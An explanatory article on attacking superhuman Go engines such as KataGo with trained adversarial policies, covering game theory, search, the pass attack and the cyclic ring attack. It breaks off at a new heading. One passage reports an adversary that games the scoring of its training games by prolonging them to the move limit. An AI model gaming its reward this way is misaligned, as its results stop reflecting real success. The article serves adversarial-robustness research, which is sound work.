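# Red-teaming superhuman game engines with trained adversaries: finding exploitable weaknesses and the limits of what the search can prove

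## How does a superhuman game engine play, and what does it mean to exploit one?

A game engine is a program that plays a board or card game. The best chess and Go engines are superhuman, meaning stronger than the best human players in ordinary play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that experts had expected grandmaster-level Go programs to be at least ten years away.

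Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. One way to red-team a game engine is to train a second program, called the adversary, solely to beat that engine, called the victim, using legal moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine. Their best adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs beat that adversary. Understanding how both can be true requires the rules of Go, an idea of how engines choose moves, and a little game theory.

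### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones of their own colour on the points of a 19×19 grid, with Black moving first. Stones never move, but the opponent can capture and remove them. Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* sets out the whole game in ten short rules, and KataGo's training games used variants of these rules.

Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the whole group comes off the board. A single white stone in the middle of the board with black stones on three of its four neighbouring points has one liberty left, which Go players call atari. If Black plays on the fourth point, the white stone comes off. If it is White's turn, White can play there instead, forming a group of two stones with three liberties.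 Stones in a group share their liberties and are captured together, so a player who loses a long group can lose dozens of points in a single move.

A group is permanently safe once it has two eyes, meaning two separate empty spaces that it encloses. If a group has only one eye, the opponent can fill its outside liberties and then play into the eye, which takes the last liberty and captures the group. This doesn't work against two eyes, because a stone played into either one leaves the other open and captures nothing. In KataGo's rules, a group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even with an unlimited run of consecutive moves. Occasionally, two opposing groups that each lack two eyes end up in a standoff called seki, where whoever moves first loses stones, so neither side plays there.

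A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection that borders only their stones, directly or through other empty intersections. White also gets a fixed bonus, called komi, for moving second. Komi was 6.5 points in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, and the half point rules out ties.

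At the end of a game, human players agree on which stones are dead, meaning that their owner could not save them, and remove those stones before counting. The Tromp–Taylor rules skip this step and count the board as it stands. A single black stone inside a large white area can therefore make the empty points around it count for neither player, unless White captures it first. Wang and colleagues used a slightly modified version that automatically removes stray stones from provably safe areas. Even so, a player who passes too early under these rules can lose a game that two humans would agree that player had won.

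### How KataGo chooses a move

Since the 1950s, game programs have combined a search function that looks ahead with an evaluation function that scores the positions the search reaches. Experts wrote most of the evaluation by hand in Deep Blue and its successors. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which replaced the handwritten evaluation with a neural network that started from random settings. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which follows the same design with a small fraction of the computation.

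The network takes in a board position and has two main outputs. Its policy head gives every possible move a probability, which serves as a first guess at which moves are worth considering. Its value head estimates who will win. An engine could play the move with the highest policy probability, which researchers call playing without search.

Monte Carlo tree search improves on that first guess. It builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are possible moves. Each pass through the tree, called a playout, starts at the root and walks down one move at a time until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. The network evaluates that new position, and the result enters the running averages of every position along the path. At each step of the walk, KataGo takes the move c with the highest score on this formula:

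V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average value found so far beneath the move, P(c) is its policy probability, N(c) is the number of playouts through it so far, and N is the total number of playouts through all the moves at that point. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves with a high policy probability and few playouts. When the playouts run out, the engine picks its move according to how many went through each candidate.

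A blind spot can survive this process. Suppose, for illustration, that a move has a policy probability of 1% and its one playout gave a value of 0.2, while a rival move with a probability of 50% stays at 0.6. The formula will not send a second playout through the neglected move until the total reaches about 5,500 playouts. If that move is the only good one, a shorter search will miss it, but a longer search will eventually find it if the value head judges the resulting positions correctly.

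Search is usually measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of the KataGo network they attacked at different visit counts, using Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger side wins. Without search, the network rated about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. With 8 visits it rated about 3,063, within the world's top 500. It became superhuman somewhere beyond 128 visits, and at 512 it rated near 4,500, when the top human was at 3,845. These estimates combine results from matches between different programs, which is valid only if a player who beats a strong player also beats everyone that player beats. The adversaries violated this assumption, so the figures are best read as KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents.

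KataGo learned all this by self-play. The engine plays both sides of a game, searching before each move. Training then adjusts the policy head towards the moves that the search preferred, and the value head towards the actual result. Because search plays better than the bare policy, copying it strengthens the policy, and the stronger policy then guides a better search. Wu reports that KataGo's main run started from random play and surpassed ELF OpenGo, a strong earlier engine, after 19 days and 4.2 million games. During self-play, a quarter of the policy's weight at the root of the tree goes to random noise, so that the search tries moves it would otherwise ignore.

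### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Go and chess are two-player zero-sum games, so what one side gains, the other loses. Here a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves, which may involve randomness. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions.

The best response to a strategy is whatever scores highest against it while it stays fixed. The value of the game, v*, is the result that the first player can guarantee against every possible opponent, and it is also the result to which the second player can hold the first. In symbols, with v(π₁, π₂) as the first player's average score:

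v* = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of v(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of v(π₁, π₂)

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least the value of the game on average, whoever the opponent is. A strategy's exploitability is how far its average result falls below the value of the game when the opponent plays a best response.

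Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. The rules are the same for both players, so the game's value is 0, and the only equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose someone plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. The table shows the average score an opponent gets by always playing the same move, broken down by the lopsided player's move.

| Reply | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Average per game |
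|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Always paper | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Always scissors | −0.50 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

A reply that mixes the three moves earns a weighted average of the payoffs in the last column, so no reply earns more than always playing paper. The lopsided player loses an average of 0.25 a game to that reply, and this loss is the strategy's exploitability.

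The same lopsided player averages 0 against someone who mixes evenly and gains 0.25 a game against someone who always plays scissors, so in a club full of scissors players it would have one of the highest ratings. Ratings measure average-case strength, which depends on who turns up to play. Worst-case strength depends only on the most damaging opponent possible, even if nobody has met that opponent yet.

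Constant paper beats the lopsided player, the lopsided player beats constant scissors, and constant scissors beats constant paper every time. Game theorists call a loop like this non-transitive. Because of such loops, an opponent can be the best response to a strong player and still be weak against other players.

Trained agents also show a gap between average and worst-case performance. Timbers and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement-learning agent on Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, and played it against a strategy that approximates equilibrium. The agent lost 0.72 a game. A best response would have won about 2.4 a game from it, averaged over the two seats, slightly more than a best response wins from a player who acts at random.

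In Go, perfect play always leads to a win for the same colour, though nobody has worked out which colour that is on the full board with the usual komi. If two perfect players play twice and swap colours, each wins once. An engine that loses 97% of its games to an adversary, with colours split equally, therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.94, where 1 means losing every game. The true figure may be higher, because the adversary may not be a best response. Computing the best response exactly would mean working through a game with around 10¹⁷⁰ decision points.

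Exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one clever losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. They suggest also asking how much training it takes to find the exploit.

### Why researchers expected self-play to be robust

One reason was theoretical. In fictitious play, an idealised form of self-play dating from 1951, each player repeatedly adopts a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. In two-player zero-sum games these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy cannot be exploited. Real self-play only loosely imitates this. An engine that trains only against its latest self can go in circles, as a rock player learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. KataGo trains on a moving window of recent games rather than the full history,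 and each round yields a modest improvement rather than the exact best response that the theorem assumes.

The circling would matter little if strong play contained few loops, and there was evidence that it does. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that the strategies of a real game are arranged like a spinning top, with height standing for skill and width for the amount of non-transitivity. The top is thin at the bottom, among players who try to lose, wide in the middle, and thin again near perfect play. In Go the middle is enormous. Each player can use the first 180 or so stones, placed harmlessly on their own half of the board, as a code that identifies their strategy, and can then win or throw the game according to a prearranged table. Such a table can hold any pattern of who beats whom, and Czarnecki and colleagues use this to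 prove that Go contains a loop of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nearly all of these strategies are absurd, and an engine should leave them behind early in training.

To check the shape, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 players per game by varying the depth and random seeds of standard search programs, and had them all play one another. They computed the equilibrium among these players, set aside every player in it as a batch, and repeated the process with the rest. A large batch means a lot of non-transitivity at that level of skill. In every real game they tried, the batches were largest at middle skill levels and shrank towards the top. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Chinese chess, found the same pattern in data from human players.

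There were also practical reasons to expect KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit, which is why Wang and colleagues chose it as a target. The network they attacked had trained on about 57 million games, and an exploit that is easy to find should turn up in self-play, where training would then remove it. Go is adversarial, so an engine that wins consistently has already faced opponents trying to beat it. Amateurs and professionals had also used KataGo as a sparring partner since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, no one had used these weaknesses against it.

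The spinning-top evidence was weaker for Go than it looks. The boards were 3×3 and 4×4, and the players were generic searches, none trained to beat a particular opponent. Such a sample would almost never include a strategy that is poor in general but beats one strong player. An adversary trained against a single frozen engine learns only to beat that engine. In another setting, Czarnecki and colleagues warned that a learning algorithm whose only task is to beat a given set of opponents may settle on a very weak strategy that happens to do so. They cited the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, an engine for the video game Dota 2.

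## How is an opponent trained to find an engine's weaknesses?

The method that Wang and colleagues used against KataGo was first used on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) investigated whether an attacker could defeat a trained agent just by acting in certain ways in front of it. Earlier attacks on such agents had tampered with their inputs, for example by adding faint noise to an image. Attackers outside the laboratory can rarely do this. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping in front of the car, but cannot edit the image.

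### Adversaries against simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues took their victims from an earlier project that had trained simulated robots by self-play in two-player contests. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids compete in a round arena and the one left standing wins. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots. The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion timesteps, and a robot chooses how to move its joints once per timestep.

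Freezing the victim makes the attacker's problem much simpler. When two players learn at once, each keeps changing the problem that the other has to solve. Once one of them stops learning, its behaviour becomes a fixed part of the environment, like gravity. Suppose that in state s the adversary takes action a and the victim takes action b, and that the function T gives the state that follows. With the victim's strategy πᵥ fixed, the adversary faces a one-player problem with its own rule for what happens next:

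T_adv(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from πᵥ(s)

A perfect solution to this problem is a best response to the victim. The attacker doesn't know πᵥ, so Gleave and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. Their algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, plays a batch of games, shifts the strategy slightly towards the actions that turned out well, and repeats. The only reward came at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. Training lasted 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the victims' training, and took about eight hours on four processor cores.

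In You Shall Not Pass, the resulting blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker trained by self-play. It never stood up but lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without touching it. This can't work in Sumo Humans, where a player who falls loses, so the adversary there learned to kneel in the centre of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against the other two sumo victims, less than ordinary opponents did.

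Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would confuse these victims, which had only ever met competent ones. They used one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move. Each won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass. In Kick and Defend they won between 30% and 50%, but this evidence is less clear because a motionless goalkeeper still wins whenever the kicker misses.

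The adversarial blocker might also have won simply because its body was in the way. To test this, Gleave and colleagues replaced the blocker's position in the runner's input with a constant, so the runner could not see the blocker. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Blocker | Against a runner that sees it | Against a blind runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker from self-play | 47% | 78% |
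| Trained adversary | 86% | 1% |

When the runner couldn't see its opponent, it did worse against an ordinary blocker, as one would expect, but the adversary became almost harmless. A body lying in the way would have tripped a blind runner too, so the adversary must have been winning through what the runner observed. Activity inside the victim's network also supported this explanation. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to that activity during normal games, and under that model the activity in games against the adversary was even less typical than in games against a random opponent.

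The attack did much worse in Sumo Ants, where the victim observes 15 numbers for the adversary's joint positions instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues took this as evidence that a victim is easier to attack when its opponent controls more of what it observes, but a comparison of only two body types is weak support for that.

A larger doubt, raised in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), is that these robots performed below human level, so they may have been vulnerable only because they weren't very good. KataGo avoided this problem because it plays Go at a superhuman level. Attacking it also required a stronger method, because a beginner playing random moves will practically never beat a strong Go engine.

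### What the attacker may do

Wang and colleagues use a threat model (a statement of the attacker's powers) in which the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. The victim is frozen, so it doesn't learn from its losses. Gleave and colleagues had defended this assumption by arguing that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that further training doesn't introduce new faults.

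The attacker also has gray-box access, meaning it can run the victim's network on any input but cannot read its weights, the numbers set by training. In the robot experiments, the attacker had less access and saw only the victim's actions. Gray-box access lets the attacker set up any Go position, even one that has never occurred in a game, and see which moves the victim would be likely to play. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has at least this much access. KataGo's weights are public, but Wang and colleagues did not use them, so that their method would also apply to a commercial engine that hides its weights.

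In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the victim again follows a fixed strategy, and the attacker can still influence it only by acting in their shared environment.

### Playing against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues combined the robot attack with the training loop that had produced KataGo, making two changes to the loop. They called the result victim-play. First, the adversary plays every training game against the frozen victim. Second, it learns only from positions where it is the adversary's turn to move, because learning from the victim's turns would teach it to play like the victim.

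The adversary has its own network, with 6 blocks of layers, while the KataGo network that was the researchers' main target has 40. They measured that one evaluation of the KataGo network takes about 48 times as much arithmetic.

### Searching with the victim's own network

The adversary also needs a different kind of search. KataGo's usual formula for walking down the tree is known as PUCT, and the full rule also covers the opponent's turns. Take V(c), P(c), N(c) and N as before, with V always measured from the point of view of the player who is searching, and let α be the constant that KataGo sets to 1.1:

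On the searcher's turn, take the move c that maximises V(c) + α × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

On the opponent's turn, take the move c that minimises V(c) − α × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

Both lines take P and V from the same network, so the search treats the opponent as a player with the same knowledge who picks the reply worst for the searcher. This is accurate in self-play. But an adversary that searched this way would predict that the victim sees through every trap the adversary could see through, so it would rarely set one.

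Wang and colleagues' replacement, adversarial Monte Carlo tree search or A-MCTS, keeps the maximising line for the adversary's own turns and changes the other:

On the victim's turn, draw the move c at random from Pᵥ, the probabilities given by the victim's policy head

Gray-box access makes Pᵥ available. A-MCTS's averages and counts also exclude positions where the victim is to move, unless the game has ended there. Wang and colleagues don't explain this choice, but the adversary's network trains only on the adversary's own turns, so it presumably evaluates other positions poorly.

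An invented example shows how much the change matters. Suppose the adversary can set a trap that wins the game unless the victim finds one particular reply, in which case the adversary loses. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If the adversary predicts replies with its own network, and that network gives the saving reply a probability of 90%, the trap is worth

0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.10

If it uses the victim's network, which gives the same reply only 3%, the trap is worth

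0.03 × 0 + 0.97 × 1 = 0.97

If an ordinary move is worth 0.25, the adversary with the wrong model plays that move and never learns that the trap works, while the adversary with the right model sets the trap, wins, and trains on the result. Ordinary PUCT would value the trap even lower than 0.10, because it sends more and more playouts to the saving reply once that reply starts to look good, which pushes the trap's value towards 0.

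The prediction becomes less accurate the more the victim's actual play differs from its policy head. A victim that searches may find replies that its policy head underrates. If search led the victim to the saving reply 60% of the time, the trap would be worth 0.40, but the adversary would still value it at 0.97. Wang and colleagues therefore tried three versions of A-MCTS, which differ in how closely they imitate the victim.

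| Version | How it predicts the victim's move | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S (sample) | Draws from the victim's policy head | Close for a victim without search, too low an estimate of one that searches | One evaluation of the victim's network per predicted move |
| A-MCTS-S++ | Averages the policy head over rotated and mirrored copies of the board, as KataGo does by default | Exact for a victim without search, but still ignores search | Up to 8 times as much as S |
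| A-MCTS-R (recursive) | Runs the victim's own search at each of its turns | Exact apart from randomness, if it uses the victim's settings | S multiplied by the victim's visits |

S++ brought no measurable gain over S in matches, but R sometimes made a large difference. An adversary that had trained only against a victim without search won about 15% of its games with S and 88% with R when the victim had 8 visits per move. When the victim had 16 visits, the adversary won only 8% even with R.

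R soon requires too much computation because it simulates the victim's full search. An adversary that uses 600 visits per move against a victim with 4,096 visits needs about 2.5 million network evaluations for one move. Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries with S, even against victims that searched heavily, and S worked better than its crude model of the victim would suggest. R did not improve their strongest adversary's results against victims with up to 128 visits, because S already won nearly every game.

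A compromise that takes less computation is to simulate only a little of the victim's search. One of the researchers, a Go expert, found five games in which the adversary had reached a winning position against KataGo with a million visits and then lost it through a mistake. Rerunning the decisive move with R fixed two of the five mistakes when the adversary simulated just 10 victim visits, three when it simulated 100, and all five when it simulated 100,000. Wang and colleagues recommended light simulation for future attacks on engines that search heavily. They also proposed training a copy of the victim's network to predict the moves the victim makes after searching, which would take no more computation than S during play but would require access to the weights.

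Against a victim with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own. More visits did not help and may have hurt it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the adversary's learned strategy gains little from looking further ahead.

### From random play to a strong victim

The adversary's network starts with random weights. The threat model rules out copying the victim's weights, but Wang and colleagues also saw an advantage in random ones, since a network that already plays Go well may become a slightly better player instead of exploring odd strategies. The little evidence available supports them. When Tseng and colleagues started an adversary from the victim's own weights, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other adversaries had clearly improved. Wang and colleagues tried starting from an early KataGo network. That adversary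 learned to win only by exploiting a flaw the researchers had introduced with a hand-written rule that stopped the victim from passing too early, and it lost to KataGo without the rule.

An adversary that starts from random loses nearly every game, and a long run of losses gives it little information about what to do differently. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem in attacks on teams of cooperating agents, where mostly negative feedback early in training makes it hard for the attacker to settle on a strategy. KataGo's design helps somewhat because its network also learns to predict other outcomes, such as which player will own each point at the end, and the adversary can learn from these outcomes even in games that it loses.

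The rest of the solution is a curriculum, a sequence of victims of increasing strength. KataGo's developers have published snapshots, called checkpoints, from the whole of its training, so a weak early version of the same engine is easy to find. Wang and colleagues' longer training run had 28 stages:

1. The adversary first played checkpoint 39, a network no bigger than its own, which chose its moves without search.
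2. Whenever it won more than half of its games, it moved on to a later checkpoint. After ten such moves it faced checkpoint 505, the strongest confidently rated KataGo network at the time, still without search.
3. The victim then began to search. Its visits rose from 2 per move to 131,072 over the remaining 17 stages, roughly doubling each time, and the adversary now had to win 75% of its games to advance.

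A shorter run, against only victims that played without search, used six checkpoints and the 50% threshold. Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind, working concurrently, also raised their victim's search in steps but kept the same checkpoint throughout.

The early victims differ from the final one in more than strength. An attack that worked on checkpoint 39 early in training did not carry over well to later networks, and the finished adversary did poorly against checkpoint 39. The first stages probably help mainly by bringing a random network to the point where it wins some games and can learn from them, and less through the particular tricks it learns.

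The size of each increase in the victim's visits also matters, as Tseng and colleagues found when they trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo. In one run, going straight from 4 visits to 8 sharply cut the adversary's win rate and nearly stopped its progress, so they added stages at 5, 6 and 7. Later in that run, the curriculum moved from 128 to 256 visits too early, and the adversary learned badly until they went back to 128. They also raised the threshold for advancing from 75% to 90% at high visit counts, usually from 512 upwards. Each doubling of the victim's visits greatly increases the compute needed for training games, so it helps to learn as much as possible at lower visit counts first.

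Neither group had a firm rule for when to stop training. Wang and colleagues tested snapshots of the adversary throughout training, playing 50 games with each, and used the strongest for their main results, with more than 1,000 games for the most important figures. Tseng and colleagues say they had no consistent stopping criterion for their repeated rounds of attack. They generally aimed for either a high win rate at a chosen number of visits or a rough budget of training steps. They add that progress is hard to forecast. The adversary from the 28-stage run made little headway for a few hundred GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor, here an Nvidia V100) before it abruptly found a strategy that also worked against a victim using a lot of search. An attacker who had stopped earlier would have concluded that heavy search was a good defence.

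### What the method needs from its target

The attacker first needs a copy of the victim that it can query freely. An attacker who can see only the victim's moves can try to train a substitute. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) trained a network to imitate the victim while they trained the adversary. Wang and colleagues note that this took tens of millions of timesteps for robot-like control tasks, and they expect Go to need more. The copy must also choose moves in training the way the victim will in competition. KataGo's default settings for choosing moves differ between the two, and Tseng and colleagues found that their adversaries' win rates also differed greatly until they matched the settings.

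The target also needs a clear win condition, because the adversary will pursue whatever the reward measures. Go is zero-sum, so hurting the victim is the same as winning, but this isn't true of cooperative games. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports an experiment in which two agents earned rewards together by collecting coins. An adversary trained in the usual way collected no coins and reduced every victim's reward to zero. Any partner can do that to any agent, however good, so the result doesn't reveal a weakness in the victim. Similarly, Gleave and colleagues had kept to zero-sum games because even an optimal strategy may be exploitable when players need each other.

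Even in Go, an adversary can exploit the way training games are scored. In one of Tseng and colleagues' runs, training games stopped at a move limit, and the program scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to prolong games to the limit with long sequences of captures and recaptures, and the researchers worried that it would settle for positions that looked won at the cut-off but would have been lost if play had continued. When they began counting games that reached the limit as losses, the share of such games fell from 59% to 22%. It fell to zero after they made the penalty heavier than that for the worst ordinary defeat.

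Finally, each game has to take little computation, because the adversary needs to play so many. The shorter of Wang and colleagues' runs took about 92,000 games and 20 GPU-days, and the longer one took about a million games and 2,223 GPU-days. The longer run used fewer than 2% as many games as KataGo's own training but about 14% as much computation, because in its late stages the adversary played a victim that searched heavily. Training against much stronger settings is impractical. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, so a single game in which it makes 100 moves would last more than four days. The attacker therefore has to train against versions of the victim that search less, then play a small number of test games to see whether the attack still works at full strength.

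## What did trained opponents find in KataGo?

Wang and colleagues ran their method against KataGo twice. The shorter run, against KataGo without search, found a trick that depends on how computers count the score. The researchers blocked it with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary for much longer. That adversary found the cyclic attack, in which it captures a ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. The attack beats KataGo even at superhuman settings.

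### The pass attack

The adversary from the shorter run won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, or 99.9%. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days, about 0.13% of the computation that went into KataGo.

The adversary walls off one corner of the board and scatters loose stones over the rest, which KataGo controls. A human player would consider the loose stones dead. When KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, which ends the game, and the program counts the board as it stands. Because KataGo passed before making its areas provably safe, the loose stones stay on the board and the territory around them doesn't count for KataGo.

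Invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the adversary, playing Black, has 30 stones around a corner that contains 60 empty points, and 30 loose stones elsewhere. KataGo has 60 stones, and the other 181 points are empty and border both colours, so they count for neither player. With White's komi of 6.5, the score is

Black: 30 + 60 + 30 = 120

White: 60 + 6.5 = 66.5

If KataGo had played on and captured the loose stones, it would have owned everything outside the corner:

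Black: 30 + 60 = 90

White: 271 + 6.5 = 277.5

Wang and colleagues examined 250 games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and it won the other three, in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last move, its value head always put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86. The adversary's much smaller network put its own chance of winning at 98.6%, and it won 98.8% of the games, so a neural network can learn to judge these positions. The researchers conjecture that KataGo misjudges them because they look so different from its self-play games.

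Some people suspected that KataGo was only passing as a human would once the game was clearly won. KataGo has optional settings that encourage this, but the researchers had switched them off. KataGo also lost under scoring rules that its network received as an input and had trained on at least as often as any other set. Still, two human players would have agreed that KataGo had won, so it is debatable whether the pass attack counts as an exploit.

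Wang and colleagues found part of this weakness without training, using several simple opponents they wrote by hand. One of them plays random legal moves as close to the edge as it can. Playing White, it won 45% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and every game against an older, weaker KataGo network. These scripted opponents usually won because of komi and almost never won as Black, while the trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

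The pass attack quickly becomes less effective once KataGo uses search. The adversary could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more, so it never beat a superhuman version of the engine.

### The rule that stopped it

To confirm that passing caused the losses, Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside its own pass-alive territory, the areas that its pass-alive groups enclose. The change also prevented KataGo from playing inside that territory, because filling it in could eventually make KataGo lose the whole area.

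The adversary then lost all 1,000 games in one test and all 1,600 in another. The rule barely affected KataGo's ordinary strength. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

The rule has drawbacks, though. KataGo now keeps playing when the game is clearly won or lost, which frustrates human opponents. It also mishandles seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones. In an example from Wang and colleagues, KataGo, as Black, leads by 8.5 points and only needs to pass. The original version passes and wins, but the patched version has to move, so it plays into the seki, loses its stones there and loses the game by 25.5 points. The adversary that started from an early KataGo network learned to set up this situation repeatedly.

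### How the cyclic attack developed

Wang and colleagues ran the longer training against the patched KataGo for 545 million steps. Their Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, followed the adversary's progress by reviewing sample games from about every tenth of the run.

No consistent strategy was apparent in the early games. By about 220 million training steps, the adversary reliably beat KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to build one very large group with few liberties, which was sometimes ring-shaped but more often not. It then surrounded the group with single stones that KataGo could capture on its next move. KataGo would fail to detect that the group was running out of liberties, and the adversary would capture the group. This hardly ever worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits.

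From about 270 million steps onwards, the adversary mostly captured rings. Until nearly 500 million steps, though, it still struggled against a victim that used search. Pelrine thought the difference was how far ahead KataGo had to look to see the trap. Successful attacks on KataGo with 4,096 visits seemed to need at least three moves between KataGo's decisive mistake and the capture, and the earlier attacks often had fewer.

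His review also suggests why the finished adversary does badly against a much weaker KataGo network. The weak network does not seem to detect the trap any better than the strong one, but when it is far ahead it makes many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happen to save the threatened group.

The researchers did not know about the ring weakness when they started training. They learned of it from the adversary's games.

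### A cyclic game, move by move

In a typical game that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the adversary played White.

White's opening moves were poor. Before the tenth move, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, White began to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead, because it had no room to make two eyes. White's other moves mostly stayed on the second and third lines from the edge, which left the centre to Black. The researchers suspect that leaving the centre to Black helps White later, because KataGo is already strong there and tends to leave White's moves there unanswered.

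At move 74, White started using its dead stones. Over the next hundred or so moves, it surrounded Black's stones in the top left. Those stones were connected in a closed ring around White's small group.

Until move 189, Black could have saved the ring with one straightforward move and gone on to win by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere, and at move 189 White made the capture unavoidable. The game went on for another 109 moves, but Black had no way to make up the loss.

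KataGo badly misjudges its chances in such games. Its estimate of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In some games the estimate swings wildly first. In one that included a ko, where the players take turns recapturing single stones at the same spot, it jumped up and down between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change much more slowly.

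### How often it wins

The cyclic adversary used 600 visits per move in every game in this table. Wang and colleagues tested it against both the patched and the original KataGo to check that it was not exploiting a side effect of the passing rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Wins against patched KataGo | Wins against original KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% (1,048 games) | 100% (1,000 games) |
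| 4,096 | 95.7% (1,052 games) | 97.3% (1,000 games) |
| 1 million | – | 82% (50 games) |
| 10 million | – | 72% (50 games) |

The results at 4,096 visits are solid, and at that setting KataGo is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. The last two rows are less precise. With 50 games, a 95% confidence interval around 72% runs from about 58% to 84%, so the drop from 82% to 72% could be chance. To finish the games in reasonable time, the researchers also ran the searches on many parallel threads (10 at a million visits and 1,024 at ten million), which makes an engine somewhat weaker for the same number of visits. Even so, ten million visits is about a hundred times as many as ELF OpenGo used in its games against professionals.

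The games usually end in a large win or a large loss. In the sample games on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary beats the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and loses by 155.5 and 231.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap, so it has little left if KataGo escapes.

KataGo may have escaped without detecting the threat. The expert analysis covered ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits. In all ten, the adversary had set up a ring or a ring missing one stone. In four, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but made a mistake. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another group. These moves could have been deliberate rescues, but they also looked like routine moves to finish a game already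 won.

The attack needs room. On boards of at least 12×12, the adversary builds rings and wins games. On smaller boards it does neither.

### Why more search helps only partly

Search relies on the value head to evaluate the positions it reaches, and the value head evaluates ring positions incorrectly. Its estimates therefore give little sign of danger until the search reaches the capture, or a position close enough to the capture that the estimates reflect the danger.

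To measure how much search KataGo needs to find a winning move, Pelrine picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits against an earlier version of the adversary. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win. When the researchers reran the move with more search, KataGo preferred a winning move in five of the ten positions with 100,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

The final adversary set deeper traps than the earlier one. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games it won against KataGo playing with a million visits, then gave KataGo a billion visits to find the right move. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. They also counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture, using 25 games for each adversary. The average was 6.4 moves for the earlier adversary, against KataGo at 1,600 visits, and 8.4 for the final one, against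 KataGo at ten million. Training against victims that searched more probably taught the adversary to hide the capture further ahead.

### What the attack cost

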